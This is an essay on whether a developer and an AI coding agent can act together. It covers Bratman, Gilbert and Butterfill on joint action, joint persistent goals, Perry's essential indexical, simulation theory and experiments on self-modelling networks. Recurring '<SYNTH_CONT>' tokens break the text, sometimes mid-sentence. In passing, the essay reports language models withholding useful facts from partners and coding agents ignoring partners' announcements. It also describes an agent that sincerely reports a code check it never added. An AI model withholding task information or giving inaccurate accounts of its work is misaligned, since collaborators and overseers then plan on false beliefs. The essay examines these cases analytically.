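Macrine argues that redesigning interfaces will do more than educating users. In the shop, the editor could show which version of each file the agent last read and list what the agent has recorded about the developer's preferences. She could then correct her model of the agent and its model of her, whether or not she thinks it has a mind.

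## Shared intentions and joint commitments

Two strangers happen to be walking side by side along a crowded pavement. Each watches the other's pace, guesses which way the other will step, and knows that the other is doing the same. They model each other well enough not to collide, but they aren't taking a walk together. Two friends who are taking a walk together might move in exactly the same way. But if one person turns into a side street without a word, a stranger will walk on, while a friend will stop and ask what is going on.

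Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, uses the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's example of pedestrians on a crowded pavement to show that acting together takes more than mutual adjustment. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, make the same point about drivers. Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate through signs and the rules of the road, but drivers in a convoy are doing something together. Researchers disagree about what the convoy has that ordinary traffic lacks, and the answer affects whether a developer and her coding agent can act together or can only adjust to each other.

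### Plans that interlock

Bratman starts from how one person plans. Somebody who intends to visit Boston next month has to work out how to get there and can't book a trip to Paris for the same days. Bratman thinks that people can act together by having ordinary intentions like this one about what they will both do. For two people travelling to Boston, he gives five conditions:

1. Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston.
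2. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention. Somebody who plans to bring the other along in the boot of the car fails this condition.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other on the way.
4. Other things being equal, each keeps the intention if, and only if, the other does. Perhaps going alone would be no fun, or each needs the other's help, or they have exchanged promises.
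5. All of this is largely out in the open. An earlier version of the account required common knowledge.

If one traveller can't manage the luggage, the other has a reason to help. The other traveller intends the joint trip, and it won't happen without that help, so failing to help would be irrational in the same way as never buying a ticket. Bratman explains this without appealing to a promise or a duty.

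Suppose the developer and the agent are moving the shop's refunds to pence, with her changing the refund page and the agent changing the calculation behind it. An agent that aims only to finish the calculation will stop when its own tests pass, but one that aims to make refunds work through both her page and its calculation will also check what her page needs from the calculation. Software can meet Bratman's conditions in this way if an intention is just a state that guides planning. But the coding agents that ignored their partners' announcements showed that keeping to those conditions is harder. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) warns that writing a goal in machine-readable form doesn't ensure that people and agents interpret it compatibly, or that it stays current.

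*Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on legal liability for harm involving AI agents, applies a version of these conditions and is more sceptical. It argues that such agents create a "functional illusion" of shared activity, because current systems don't form "we-intentions", have no normative commitments and can't take part in genuine common knowledge. But Bratman requires only ordinary intentions about what both parties will do, so the objection about we-intentions depends on whether an agent can intend anything at all. The objection about common knowledge depends on whether information that a system can use counts as knowledge. Bratman's fourth condition requires each party to keep going while the other does, but doesn't require a normative commitment to do so.

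### Too demanding for toddlers

Young children tidy up toys together and take turns pulling handles to make a toy dog sing. Several psychologists think that such activities, which start around the first birthday, help children learn to understand minds. Butterfill (2012), in *Joint Action and Development*, points out that if the psychologists are right, Bratman's account of shared intention can't describe what these children are doing. The account requires intentions about the other person's intentions, and a child who can form those already has much of the understanding that joint action is supposed to help produce.

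Bratman replies that the more complex intentions can be tacit. They may be no more than a tendency to keep track of the other person's part and to be annoyed with oneself for failing to support it. He also claims only that his conditions are sufficient, so toddlers might act together without meeting them. Carpenter (2009) defends the account more directly, with evidence that by their first birthday children have most of the abilities it requires. If so, joint action must help to develop something other than those abilities.

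Butterfill proposes a less demanding kind of joint action. Amin and Bertram are getting a large barrel into a boat, and they have a shared goal if four things are true:

- Both direct their actions at the same outcome, which is the barrel being in the boat.
- Each can identify the other without relying on knowledge of that goal.
- Each expects the other to act towards it.
- Each expects it to come about through both their efforts.

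These expectations can lead Amin to take one end of the barrel instead of throwing his arms around the middle. He has to know what Bertram's actions are aimed at, but he doesn't have to think about Bertram's intentions. Butterfill accepts that Bratman has described one kind of joint action and offers this as another.

A current coding agent could meet all four conditions, but they may be too weak. *Shared Goals and Development* (2015) argues from a counterexample that they can't play one of the roles Butterfill gives them, which is to let people choose means suited to working together. The conditions don't cover what each person thinks the other expects, so Amin could meet them while believing that Bertram hasn't noticed him. He would then work around Bertram instead of waiting for him to lift. The developer in the voucher story had a similar problem, because she was wrong about what the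 agent thought.

Understanding a partner may also not be enough to make an agent collaborate. In *Understanding and sharing intentions*, Tomasello and colleagues (2005) note that some other primates understand more about intentional action than researchers once believed, yet don't take part in social and cultural life as children do. They propose that only humans have evolved for "shared intentionality", or collaboration with shared goals and coordinated plans. Similarly, some language models have understood a task but withheld useful facts from their partners.

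Butterfill's objection applies here too, because Tomasello has explained shared goals in Bratman's terms while also claiming that collaboration drives the development of human thought. Even if only humans evolved this disposition, training might produce something like it in a machine.

### What Marta can demand of José

Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, asks what people mean when they say they are doing something together. In her example, Marta and José are walking to the bank. If José stops halfway, Marta is in a position to demand an explanation, and even to demand that he keep walking, while it isn't obvious that a bystander is. If José announces that he is going home, Marta may feel he should have got her agreement first. The details depend on what the two have understood. For example, if people fall into step on Fifth Avenue and understand that they will walk together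 only as long as it suits them both, each can stop freely.

Gilbert explains shared intentions in terms of joint commitment. Two people form a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness for it and this is common knowledge between them. It commits them to pursue a goal "as a body", which means acting so that together they resemble a single person with that goal. Because they made the commitment together, neither can cancel it alone, and each has the standing to demand that the other keep to it. The resulting obligation isn't a moral one, so two burglars can owe each other their parts in a burglary even though neither should commit it.

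The account also covers a case that fails Bratman's conditions. Suppose Marta secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway, José secretly plans to complain about his knee, and neither intends to reach the bank. Gilbert holds that getting to the bank can still be their collective goal, because they are jointly committed to it.

Bratman agrees that people who act together often have obligations to each other, but he denies that these obligations are what make an activity joint. He asks whether anyone owes anything when a shared walk lasts only a moment, when one party joined under threat, or when the joint activity is torture. He also imagines a string quartet whose members admire Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, and insist that they have no obligations to one another. Gilbert can answer the torture case, since the obligations she describes aren't moral. The quartet is harder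 for her to explain, because the players openly reject the obligations that she thinks make their playing joint.

*Intuitions about Joint Commitment* presented controlled scenarios to people with no training in the subject. Their responses suggested a possible link between commitment and joint action but gave no evidence that commitment is essential to it. This counts against Gilbert more than Bratman, because she aims to capture the idea behind ordinary talk of joint action. The researchers doubt that intuitions are a good basis for a theory of joint action.

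### Goals that nobody can drop quietly

Computer scientists have used "commitment" in a weaker sense, for a goal that an agent doesn't give up without a good reason. In lecture slides, the computer scientist Peter Stone sets out the version for a single agent. The agent has a persistent goal *p*, relative to a reason *q*, if *p* is false, the agent wants *p* to be true, and it will keep wanting this until *p* is true, *p* is impossible or *q* is false.

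Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, extended this to teams. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Hector J. Levesque et al.'s On Acting Together*, explains why the extension can't simply replace each agent's beliefs with mutual beliefs, which are like common knowledge except that they can be false. Mutual belief is the same for everybody, so this replacement would leave out the case where one member privately finds out that the goal is met or hopeless.

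Levesque and colleagues therefore give each member a weaker goal, which the member can have in either of two ways:

- The member believes that *p* is still to be achieved and wants to achieve it.
- The member believes that *p* is true, impossible or no longer relevant, and wants the whole team to believe this mutually.

The team has a joint persistent goal to achieve *p* if its members mutually believe that *p* is false and that they all want it to be true. They must also continue to mutually believe that each has the weaker goal until they mutually believe that *p* is true, impossible or irrelevant.

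Suppose two coding agents are converting the shop to pence, one working on payments and the other on refunds. Here *p* is that the whole shop uses pence by Friday, and *q* is that the payment company accepts pence.

1. On Wednesday the payments agent reads a notice that the company will no longer accept pence, so *q* is false.
2. If it has only a persistent goal of its own, it can now stop. The refunds agent carries on converting code that somebody will have to convert back.
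3. If the two have a joint persistent goal, the payments agent stops converting code but acquires a new goal, which is that both agents mutually believe *q* is false. It sends a message.
4. The network may lose the message, so the agent keeps this goal until it has good evidence that the news is out in the open. A notice on a task board that both agents have to check before every edit would provide it.
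5. The refunds agent reads the notice, and both are free to do something else.

The payments agent would have to do the same if it found that a colleague had already converted the whole shop, or that the old database couldn't store amounts in pence.

Confirmations sent over an unreliable network never produce full mutual belief, as the electronic mail game shows, so a real system has to accept a high probability rather than certainty, or use a shared display. The rule also depends on what an agent believes, so an agent that wrongly believes it has added a check to the code will sincerely report that the check is there. Running the tests would catch the error.

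### Which conditions a machine can meet

The definition of a joint persistent goal doesn't require agents that can have obligations. A program meets most of the definition if it posts a notice before it stops and keeps posting until the other program has read it. The table applies the same test to the other accounts.

| What acting together requires | What this asks of the developer's coding agent | Are information and control enough? |
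|---|---|---|
| Interlocking intentions and meshing plans | It aims at the joint result and fits its plan to hers | Yes, if an intention is a state that guides planning |
| Persisting while the other does | It keeps a record of the task between sessions | Yes |
| Openness | Both can see the same up-to-date record | Yes, if usable information counts as knowledge |
| A shared goal | It expects the result to come from her edits and its own | Yes |
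| Shared intentionality | It tends to join in and help | For the behaviour, yes; for a motive like a child's, unclear |
| A joint persistent goal | It reports what it privately learns about the task | Yes |
| A joint commitment | It owes her its part and can demand hers | No |

The philosopher Marco Mattei (2025) proposes a condition that falls between the last row and the rest. People acting together have to guide what they do so that the result isn't a fluke. Mattei argues that this joint guidance consists of representing the task as a joint one and having a sense of joint commitment. The representation is information, while the sense of commitment is a state of mind that a person can have without owing anybody anything. A machine could probably have a state that affects its behaviour in the same way, but this wouldn't give the developer a right to anything.

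### Holding a machine to its word

If acting together requires a joint commitment, there is a simple argument that no current AI agent can be a partner:

1. A partner is someone whom the other party can hold to a commitment.
2. People can hold someone to a commitment only if that person can recognise a demand as legitimate and answer for failing to meet it.
3. The developer can correct, restart or replace a coding agent, but her complaint is only more input to it.
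4. She therefore can't hold it to a commitment, and it isn't her partner.

The second step resembles the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea that resentment and gratitude make sense only towards someone with the competence and authority to respond to moral demands. *AI and the second person standpoint*, a forum post, applies this idea to AI. The third step is open to challenge, since an agent can apologise, explain what went wrong and repair it. But the agent would also have to be entitled to make demands of the developer. If she closes the session halfway through the job, few people would think the agent has the standing to rebuke her, as José could rebuke Marta.

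Bratman and Butterfill would reject the first step, and so would those who think that partners can have unequal roles. Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Quasi-Sociality*, look for a category between using a tool and interacting socially, and discuss whether future language models might be junior participants in "asymmetric joint actions". *From tools to social agents* argues that such cases are possible because different kinds of system can realise social abilities in different ways. Adults already do things together with toddlers, who are held responsible for very little. But adults hold toddlers to small promises partly so that they will grow up to keep larger ones, whereas a coding agent that keeps no record between sessions can't learn from being told off.

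Another reply is that the commitment belongs to whoever deploys the agent. The company that supplies the agent can promise that the agent will report unfinished work, and the developer can hold the company to that promise. Gilbert's theory partly allows for this, since people can become jointly committed through a process they accepted in advance, such as letting one of them decide. A company might similarly agree in advance to be bound by what its agent undertakes to do. This gives the developer somebody to complain to, but it also concedes that the developer's partner is the company rather than the agent, which is the means by which the company does its part.

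The last reply is that reliability can replace obligation. According to *The Sense of Commitment*, one function of commitments is to keep people's behaviour predictable when their desires change, so that others can plan around it. An agent that always finishes a job or reports that it can't would be just as easy to plan around. In *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, a response to Bratman, Gilbert imagines a firm that designs creatures to her specification. They understand that a joint commitment overrides their own contrary desires and that they can't cancel it alone. An engineer could copy their behaviour without settling whether the creatures have obligations to anyone.

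For most work on the shop, that would be enough. But the developer needs a record to establish reliability, and she has none for a new kind of task or a newly released model, which is where a colleague's promise would help most. Reliability also doesn't commit her to anything in return, and people may exploit a machine that they expect to cooperate, as Deroy's participants did. Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, discuss designing robots that elicit a sense of commitment from people. That sense of commitment might make people keep up their side, but it might also lead a developer to keep working with a bad agent out of loyalty to something that owes her nothing.

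## Does modelling another mind require self-awareness?

Suppose the developer wrongly believes that her coding agent has read the new pricing file. To correct her, the agent has to represent her belief about the agent itself and compare that belief with its record of the files it has opened. It seems natural to call this self-awareness, and there are several well-known arguments that nothing can understand another mind without it. Whether these arguments succeed depends on what "self-awareness" means.

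### Five things called self-awareness

Researchers use the word very broadly. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness*, list a sense of agency, ownership of a body, self-recognition, feelings such as hunger, awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, and memories of one's own life. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, divides self-awareness into knowing facts about oneself, knowing that they apply to oneself, introspection, and the ability to evaluate one's own goals and change them. That last ability may matter for making commitments, but an agent can predict a partner without it. For modelling a partner, it helps to separate five things:

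- *Informational access.* A system's states are available to it for report, reasoning or control.
- *A self-model.* The system represents itself, its abilities and its current state.
- *Self-locating information.* The system has information that it knows to be about itself.
- *Privileged access.* The system can learn about its own states in a way that an outside observer with the same public evidence can't.
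- *Phenomenal consciousness.* There is something it is like to be in the system's states.

A web server can have informational access to its own state, and even a self-model, without privileged access. Suppose it counts the requests waiting in its queue, displays the number, and rejects new requests when the number passes 200. It has informational access to its queue length. If it also stores how fast it usually clears requests, it can predict delays, which gives it a very small self-model. But if its traffic is public, it has no privileged access to its queue length, because anyone can calculate the same number by subtracting the responses sent from the requests received.

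People with blindsight have damage to the part of the brain that first processes vision. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues described a patient who said he saw nothing in one part of his visual field. When they pressed him to guess, he could point to lights there and tell apart lines at different angles far more often than expected by chance. Visual information guided his guesses, but he couldn't report it in the ordinary way. His self-model was also wrong, since he believed he couldn't detect anything there. Some researchers suspect that such patients have faint visual experiences that they don't describe as seeing, so what blindsight shows about consciousness is disputed.

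Suppose several agents are working on the online shop, and agent 7 needs the key to the payment database, which is in a folder it hasn't opened. It reads "agent 7 has the key" on the task board but doesn't recognize that it is agent 7, so it writes to agent 7 to ask for the key and waits for a reply.

| | Server | Blindsight patient, for the blind area | Agent 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational access | Yes, to its queue length | Partial, since the information guides guesses but not ordinary reports | It can report that agent 7 has the key, but not that it has the key itself |
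| Self-model | Minimal | Yes, but wrong about this ability | It has a true description of agent 7, which it doesn't apply to itself |
| Self-locating information | Built into the wiring | Yes | No |
| Privileged access | No, if its traffic is public | No, he learns how well he guesses from the experimenters | No |
| Phenomenal consciousness | Almost certainly not | Yes, though by his own account not of the lights | The example leaves this open |

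### The trail of sugar

Agent 7 made a version of the mistake that the philosopher John Perry describes in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry was following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack so he could tell them about the mess. The trail got thicker with every lap. Finally he realised the sack was in his own trolley, and he stopped to rearrange it.

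In a course handout, *Perry on the Essential Indexical*, Sider points out that Perry's beliefs must have changed, because he stopped following the trail. Yet Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. Cohen (2008) explains in *Perry* that the new belief was one Perry would express as "I am making a mess". Perry calls beliefs about who or where one is, or what time it is, locating beliefs.

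Words like "I", "here" and "now" are indexicals: what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry claims that "I" is essential to explaining what he did, because no description can replace it. Even if he had believed "John Perry is making a mess", he would have kept walking if he had forgotten his name. Similarly, reading that agent 7 is running on the second machine doesn't help agent 7 unless it realises "I am running on the second machine".

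Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, discusses a case from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda in which a soldier performs heroic deeds in a battle and then loses his memory. The soldier could then read everything ever written about the hero without realising that he is the hero. In Ward's example, an AI system might know that systems of a certain kind should send their users regular updates, but never send any because it doesn't know that it is one of them.

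Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2013 that there is nothing special about such beliefs and that the whole topic is an illusion. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* calls Perry's answer to them devastating, and Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that essential indexicals exist, at least in the sense he originally meant. But the sceptics have a point about machines. An engineer could connect the label "agent 7" directly to one program's controls, so that the program opens the database whenever "agent 7 should open the database" appears on the board, without working out that it is agent 7.

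The engineer has worked out the answer for the program and built it into the wiring. The server's counter is similar because it can only count the server's own queue. So a machine may not need anything like the thought "I am agent 7", but something has to connect information about the agent to that agent's controls. The wiring can also be wrong. For example, if somebody starts a second copy of the program with the same label, both copies will open the database.

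### The recursion argument

When two agents model each other, each seems to meet itself in the other's mind. This suggests an argument:

1. Mutual modelling means representing the partner's model of oneself.
2. Representing the partner's model of oneself means representing oneself.
3. Representing oneself requires self-awareness.
4. Mutual modelling therefore requires self-awareness.

The first premise is true by definition, but it covers less of what partners do than one might expect. In Pitliya and colleagues' grid, the agent that went around its partner modelled where the partner was heading and didn't need to consider what the partner thought of it. Biswas and colleagues' agent held up an ingredient to see how its partner would react, but it never calculated what the partner believed about the agent itself. So an agent can respond to how others see it without representing their view.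 The premise matters in cases like the unread pricing file, where the developer will act on a false belief about the agent and the agent has to work out what that belief is.

The second premise is ambiguous. Agent 7 might read that the developer thinks agent 7 has finished the refunds. It then represents her model of agent 7 and so, in one sense, her model of itself. But without information about which agent it is, it can't check her belief against its own work. To correct her, it needs a self-model that includes its progress on the refunds, and self-locating information that links this self-model to her belief.

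In the formal models, the designer determines which part of the model represents the robot itself. A robot using a level 2 interactive POMDP has a model of the cook, which contains a model of the robot. That inner model is just another set of probabilities, and it represents the robot doing the calculation because of where the designer placed it in the equations.

Whether the third premise is true depends on the sense of self-awareness:

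- If it means having a self-model and self-locating information, the premise is true, but it adds almost nothing to the second.
- If it means privileged access, the premise is false, because public evidence can be enough. The agent can look up which files it has opened in a log that the developer can read too. SAMI traced its mistake about a student's location with a written description of its own processing. A blindsight patient could learn from the experimenters' scores that his guesses are good, and tell a partner to rely on them.
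- If it means phenomenal consciousness, nothing in the argument supports it. A record of opened files can correct the developer's belief whether or not there is anything it is like to have that record.

A defender of the self-awareness requirement could claim that only conscious beings can represent anything. This would mean that an unconscious machine couldn't even represent that a marble is in a basket. The argument would then rest on a claim about representation in general, not on recursion, and that claim would need its own defence.

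The remaining requirements are informational access, a self-model and self-locating information. The self-model can be small, because it only has to cover facts about the agent that the partner has beliefs about and that affect what the two should do. For some tasks it might be a list of files, and for others it might include how likely the agent's answers are to be right, which is often worth telling a partner.

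### Consulting one's own mind

Another argument is that people understand each other by drawing on their own experience. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup let chimpanzees spend days with a mirror, then put red dye on their faces while they were unconscious. When they next saw their reflections, they touched the marks. Gallup later argued that an animal that can direct its attention to itself can use its own experience to infer what others experience. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey went further and proposed that consciousness evolved for this purpose, as an "inner eye" that let our ancestors observe their own reasons and feelings and so anticipate other people's.

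The philosopher Alvin Goldman described in more detail how this could work. Applied to the voucher bug, his account goes as follows:

1. The developer imagines having the agent's beliefs and aims. The function returns pounds, and she has to write the code for a £5 voucher.
2. She runs her own decision-making on these pretend inputs, without acting on the result.
3. She notices what she has decided, which is to subtract 5.
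4. She expects the agent to do the same.

This is called simulation. It doesn't require her to have a theory of how minds work, because her own mind is a working example. Simulation also explains a common error. If she forgets to set aside her own knowledge that the function returns pence, she will predict that the agent's code handles pence correctly. Goldman thought that the third step takes introspection, because she has to recognise that the result is a decision and identify which one. If everyone who understands others does so by simulating them, and simulation needs introspection, then understanding others requires self-awareness in that sense.

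The mirror test is weak evidence that modelling another mind requires self-awareness. Passing it shows that a chimpanzee can recognise the body in the mirror as its own, like a shopper who sees somebody with a leaking sack in a mirror and then realises that he is that person. It doesn't show that the chimpanzee knows its own beliefs. Children usually recognise themselves in a mirror by about the age of two, but take around two more years to pass the Sally-Anne test. Most monkeys fail the mirror test, although monkeys appear to understand whether others know something. Li and colleagues also question using the mirror test as the only criterion of self-awareness.

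Humphrey's proposal is about how people came to understand each other, and machines might do it differently. Even in people, the inner eye would be useful because of the information it supplies, and whether that information has to come with an experience is a separate question.

Robert Gordon, another philosopher, agreed that people simulate each other but denied that they need introspection to do it. If somebody asks whether you think it will rain, you look at the sky rather than examine your own mind. Similarly, while pretending to be the agent, the developer asks what the function returns and what code to write. She uses her own mind to answer these questions but doesn't have to observe it. When the pretence ends, she attributes the answers to the agent.

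She still has to recognise "subtract 5" as the agent's decision instead of her own, but this only takes a record of whose situation she is considering, which is closer to self-locating information than to introspection. If Gordon is right, a simulator needs to be able to run its own decision-making on pretend inputs and keep the results apart from its own plans.

### Agents that put themselves in their partner's place

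A machine can do this. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) cites both Gordon and Goldman among its inspirations. In the paper's games, two players each have a goal the other can't see. An agent's neural network takes in the state of the game, the goal of the player it is acting as, and a guess at the other player's goal. It outputs a probability for each possible move.

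The agent chooses its own move by running the network from its own position. It interprets its partner's last move by running the same network from the partner's position, with the two goals swapped. It then adjusts its guess about the partner's goal so that the network assigns a higher probability to the move the partner made. In most of the experiments, it made ten of these adjustments at every step.

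One game has twelve coins in three colours. Each player secretly has a colour, and the two share a score:

(coins of one player's colour)² + (coins of the other's colour)² − (coins of the remaining colour)²

If the players collect three coins of each player's colour and one of the remaining colour, they score 9 + 9 − 1 = 17. A player who doesn't know the partner's colour can't tell which of the other coins will raise the score. The simulating agents collected clearly more coins of their partner's colour than of the remaining one. Raileanu and colleagues compared them with agents that had learned to predict the partner's next move without inferring a goal. These agents predicted about half of the moves correctly, but collected as many coins of the remaining colour as of their partner's.

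In the second game, where players compete for ingredients, the simulating agents won 75 to 80% of the time against the other designs. Their advantage was smaller in a game where one player has to hold a door open for the other. An agent can only use its own network to interpret both roles after it has learned to play both. Across the three games, the simulating agents correctly inferred the other player's goal about 60 to 80% of the time.

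These agents support Gordon's version of simulation over Goldman's. They run their own decision-making without ever describing or examining it. They have informational access to its output, and the designers supply the self-locating information through an input that specifies which player the network is acting as. There is no sign of privileged access. Only the agent can run its own network, but it uses this ability to learn about its partner rather than itself.

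The method assumes that the partner would act as the agent would in the same position. Raileanu and colleagues leave partners who differ from the agent for future work, and the method would have trouble with a cook who dislikes onions. The assumption is correct for an exact copy, but a language model doesn't necessarily use this. Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Silico-centric Theory of Mind*, told GPT-4 Turbo that a copy of itself was about to take a test of social understanding, and asked it to write extra instructions only if the copy would benefit from them. The model could do the test almost perfectly without extra instructions, but it wrote long ones in all 250 trials. They averaged 3,049 characters, slightly more than when it didn't know that the test-taker was a copy.

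Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the model failed to understand its copy's needs. The model may simply have tended to write instructions when a prompt mentioned them, and models of that time often performed better with step-by-step advice, even advice they could have written themselves. But GPT-5.2, a much newer model, had a similar difficulty in the Cat and Dog game. It relied on an identical partner to read its signal, then used the same signal for both animals. Having an identical partner helps an agent only if it works out what it would do in the partner's position.

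### Self-knowledge as mindreading turned inward

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that understanding others comes before understanding oneself, the reverse of the order that Gallup, Humphrey and Goldman assume. In his view, people have a single system for understanding minds, which evolved to interpret others, and they learn about their own beliefs and decisions by applying it to themselves. The system uses their actions, speech, inner speech and mental images as evidence. People know more about themselves than about others because they have more of this evidence. Carruthers accepts that people are more directly aware of their sensations and images, but not of their beliefs or decisions.

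He relies partly on evidence that people misreport their reasons without noticing. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right but explained their choice by its quality, as an observer might have. This shows that people can be wrong about why they chose something, but not that they lack privileged access to what they chose or what they believe.

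If people had a separate system for knowing their own minds, some should have lost that ability but kept the ability to understand other minds, or the reverse. The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argued in 2003 that such people exist. They pointed to three autistic men who could describe what they were thinking whenever a beeper went off, even though autistic people often find tests about other minds difficult. They also cited people with schizophrenia who feel that somebody else controls their thoughts or actions, but who do well on tests about other minds.

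Carruthers disputes both examples. The three men could pass at least simple theory-of-mind tests, and a feeling of outside control might come from a fault in monitoring one's actions, without any loss of knowledge of one's beliefs. There is also evidence from children who are shown a sweet tube that turns out to contain pencils, then asked what they thought was in it before they opened it. Children start to answer "sweets" at about the same age as they start to attribute false beliefs to others. A single system would produce this result, but so would two systems that share the concept of belief.

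There are too few clear cases to settle how many systems there are, but the simulation argument faces a problem on either account. If Nichols and Stich are right about schizophrenia, people can understand others even when their knowledge of their own minds is damaged. If Carruthers is right, understanding others can't depend on introspecting one's own beliefs, because such introspection itself uses the ability to understand others.

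An AI agent could easily have the kind of self-knowledge Carruthers describes. If it rereads its own messages and concludes that it must have mistaken the developer's question for a request, it has interpreted itself from evidence the developer could also have used. Experiments on what language models can report about their own states test whether they also have any privileged access to those states.

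### Experienced interaction

The philosophers Shaun Gallagher and Dan Zahavi object to an assumption shared by simulation and inference theories, that other minds are hidden and people have to work out what is in them. When a colleague winces at a message, we usually see that she is annoyed. Babies follow other people's gaze and take turns exchanging sounds and smiles years before they pass a false-belief test. According to this phenomenological view, understanding others depends first on bodily interaction that the participants experience, and people fall back on reasoning about beliefs when ordinary interaction fails.

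Zahavi adds that every experience includes a minimal awareness of it as one's own, even without reflection. If both claims are right, understanding others depends on phenomenal consciousness and the minimal self-awareness that comes with it. A coding agent without experiences would then lack the foundation for understanding anyone, even if it answered questions about the developer's beliefs well.

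A functionalist can accept much of the description and still ask what the experience contributes. A system can follow someone's gaze, match their timing and slow down when they hesitate, as long as it detects the right signals and responds quickly enough. If some joint task required a conscious partner, it should be possible to name the task and say what an unconscious partner would get wrong.

Gallagher and Zahavi could reply that their account was never about performance, and that someone who laughs at a joke with a friend understands the friend in a way that no amount of accurate prediction could replace. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what understanding another person is. It doesn't show that the developer and the agent need such understanding to fix a voucher bug.

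The emphasis on acting in the world does help explain where self-locating information could come from. Ward reports Peter Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that animals developed a concept of self as a by-product of distinguishing what they caused from what happened around them. A coding agent also has to make this distinction, for example when it finds that a file has changed and should know whether it made the edit. A record of who made each edit may help it more than any concept of self. Ward also cites a 2023 argument that language models had no tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects, but an agent that runs a command and reads the result now has one.

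### Networks that model themselves

Another way to test the link is to give a machine a self-model and see whether it becomes a better partner. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) traces work on machine self-models back to robots that learned models of their own bodies and used them to recover from damage. In the paper's method, a network learns to predict the effects of interventions on its own internal structure. This gives the network a self-model but not privileged access, because an outside researcher could learn the same things from the same interventions.

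Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify handwritten digits, small photographs or film reviews, and at the same time to predict some of their own internal activity. Training tries to make this total as small as possible:

*w*₁ × (classification error) + *w*₂ × (average squared error of the self-predictions)

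The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how much each task matters. Training can reduce the second part by improving the predictions or by making the network's activity easier to predict, and it seems to have done the latter. Networks with the extra task became simpler on two measures of complexity, usually more so as *w*₂ grew. They were about as accurate as before in most cases, although the smallest networks failed at their main task when *w*₂ was too large.

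Premakumar and colleagues suggest that a network that learns to predict itself will also be more predictable to others, and therefore a better partner, but they didn't test this. Many ordinary training methods also simplify networks, so any benefit to partners may not depend on self-prediction.

Attention, in a brain or a neural network, gives some parts of the input more influence than others. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, called an attention schema, which helps it control its attention and work out what other people are attending to. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with artificial agents that had to avoid ghosts or clean a maze together. They compared agents with five different relationships between attention and its control. Agents with an attention schema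 did best, but Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage marginal.

In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) separated two possible benefits, being better at reading others and being easier to read. They recorded one network's attention while it classified pictures, then scrambled half of the recordings. A second network learned to tell the real recordings from the scrambled ones, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

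| Real or scrambled attention correctly identified | Judging network has a schema | Judging network has none |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded network has a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Recorded network has none | 54.6% | 52.8% |

A schema in the judging network added about 10 points when the recorded network also had one, and about 2 points when it didn't. A schema in the recorded network added 18 to 26 points. The schema didn't significantly change how well networks classified pictures or learned a new set of them, so it didn't simply make them better learners.

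The larger effect may instead be due to a mechanism that comes with the schema and switches some of the attention off completely. Farrell and colleagues recorded the attention after this switching, and recordings with many parts switched off may be easier to tell from scrambled ones, whether or not the network can predict its own attention. Testing networks that have the switching mechanism but no training in self-prediction would show whether the switching or the self-prediction matters.

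Farrell and colleagues also had pairs of networks colour in a picture together. The pairs earned points for newly coloured dots and lost points when both networks coloured the same dot on the same turn. Pairs in which both networks had a schema scored 2.04 on average, compared with 1.91 when only one had a schema and 1.76 when neither did. In the mixed pairs, the network with the schema coloured few dots and its partner coloured more and more. Farrell and colleagues infer that the partner had learned to predict the network with the schema. But the partner could also have coloured more because a network that colours few dots is easy to avoid.

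These experiments measure a self-model of one internal process and informational access to that process. The network does not have to recognise the attention it predicts as its own. The experiments provide modest evidence that self-modelling can help partners, but not that partners need it, since the pairs without a schema also coloured in the picture.

### The self-awareness index

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, claims to measure self-awareness with a guessing game. Each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. In level-k terms, level-0 players choose at random and average about 50, so a level-1 player guesses two-thirds of that, about 33, and a level-2 player guesses two-thirds of 33, about 22. Players at higher levels guess closer to 0, so a low guess suggests that a player expects the others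 to reason deeply.

Kim had 28 models play the game 50 times under each of three descriptions of their opponents: humans, other AI models, and AI models "like you". Of these, 23 typically guessed significantly lower against other AI models than against humans. Kim classified 21 of them as self-aware, excluding the other two because they guessed higher against models "like you" than against other AI models. Among the 21, the median of the typical guesses was 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models.

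But this difference only shows that the models expect AI systems to reason more deeply than people. Someone who guesses lower against economists than against schoolchildren has a view about economists, but need not be an economist or know whether they are one. Kim recognises that such a difference could reflect a general stereotype, and proposes that the response to "like you" reveals self-modelling. The classification still depends mainly on the difference between guesses against humans and guesses against AI, because a model could count as self-aware without guessing any lower against models "like you" than against other AI models.

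The words "like you" lowered a model's typical guess by an average of only 1.15 points, compared with 15.64 for the change from humans to other AI models. For 12 of the 21 models, the typical guess against other AI models was already 0, so it couldn't go any lower. When Kim compared average guesses instead, 20 of the 21 models guessed at least slightly lower against models like themselves.

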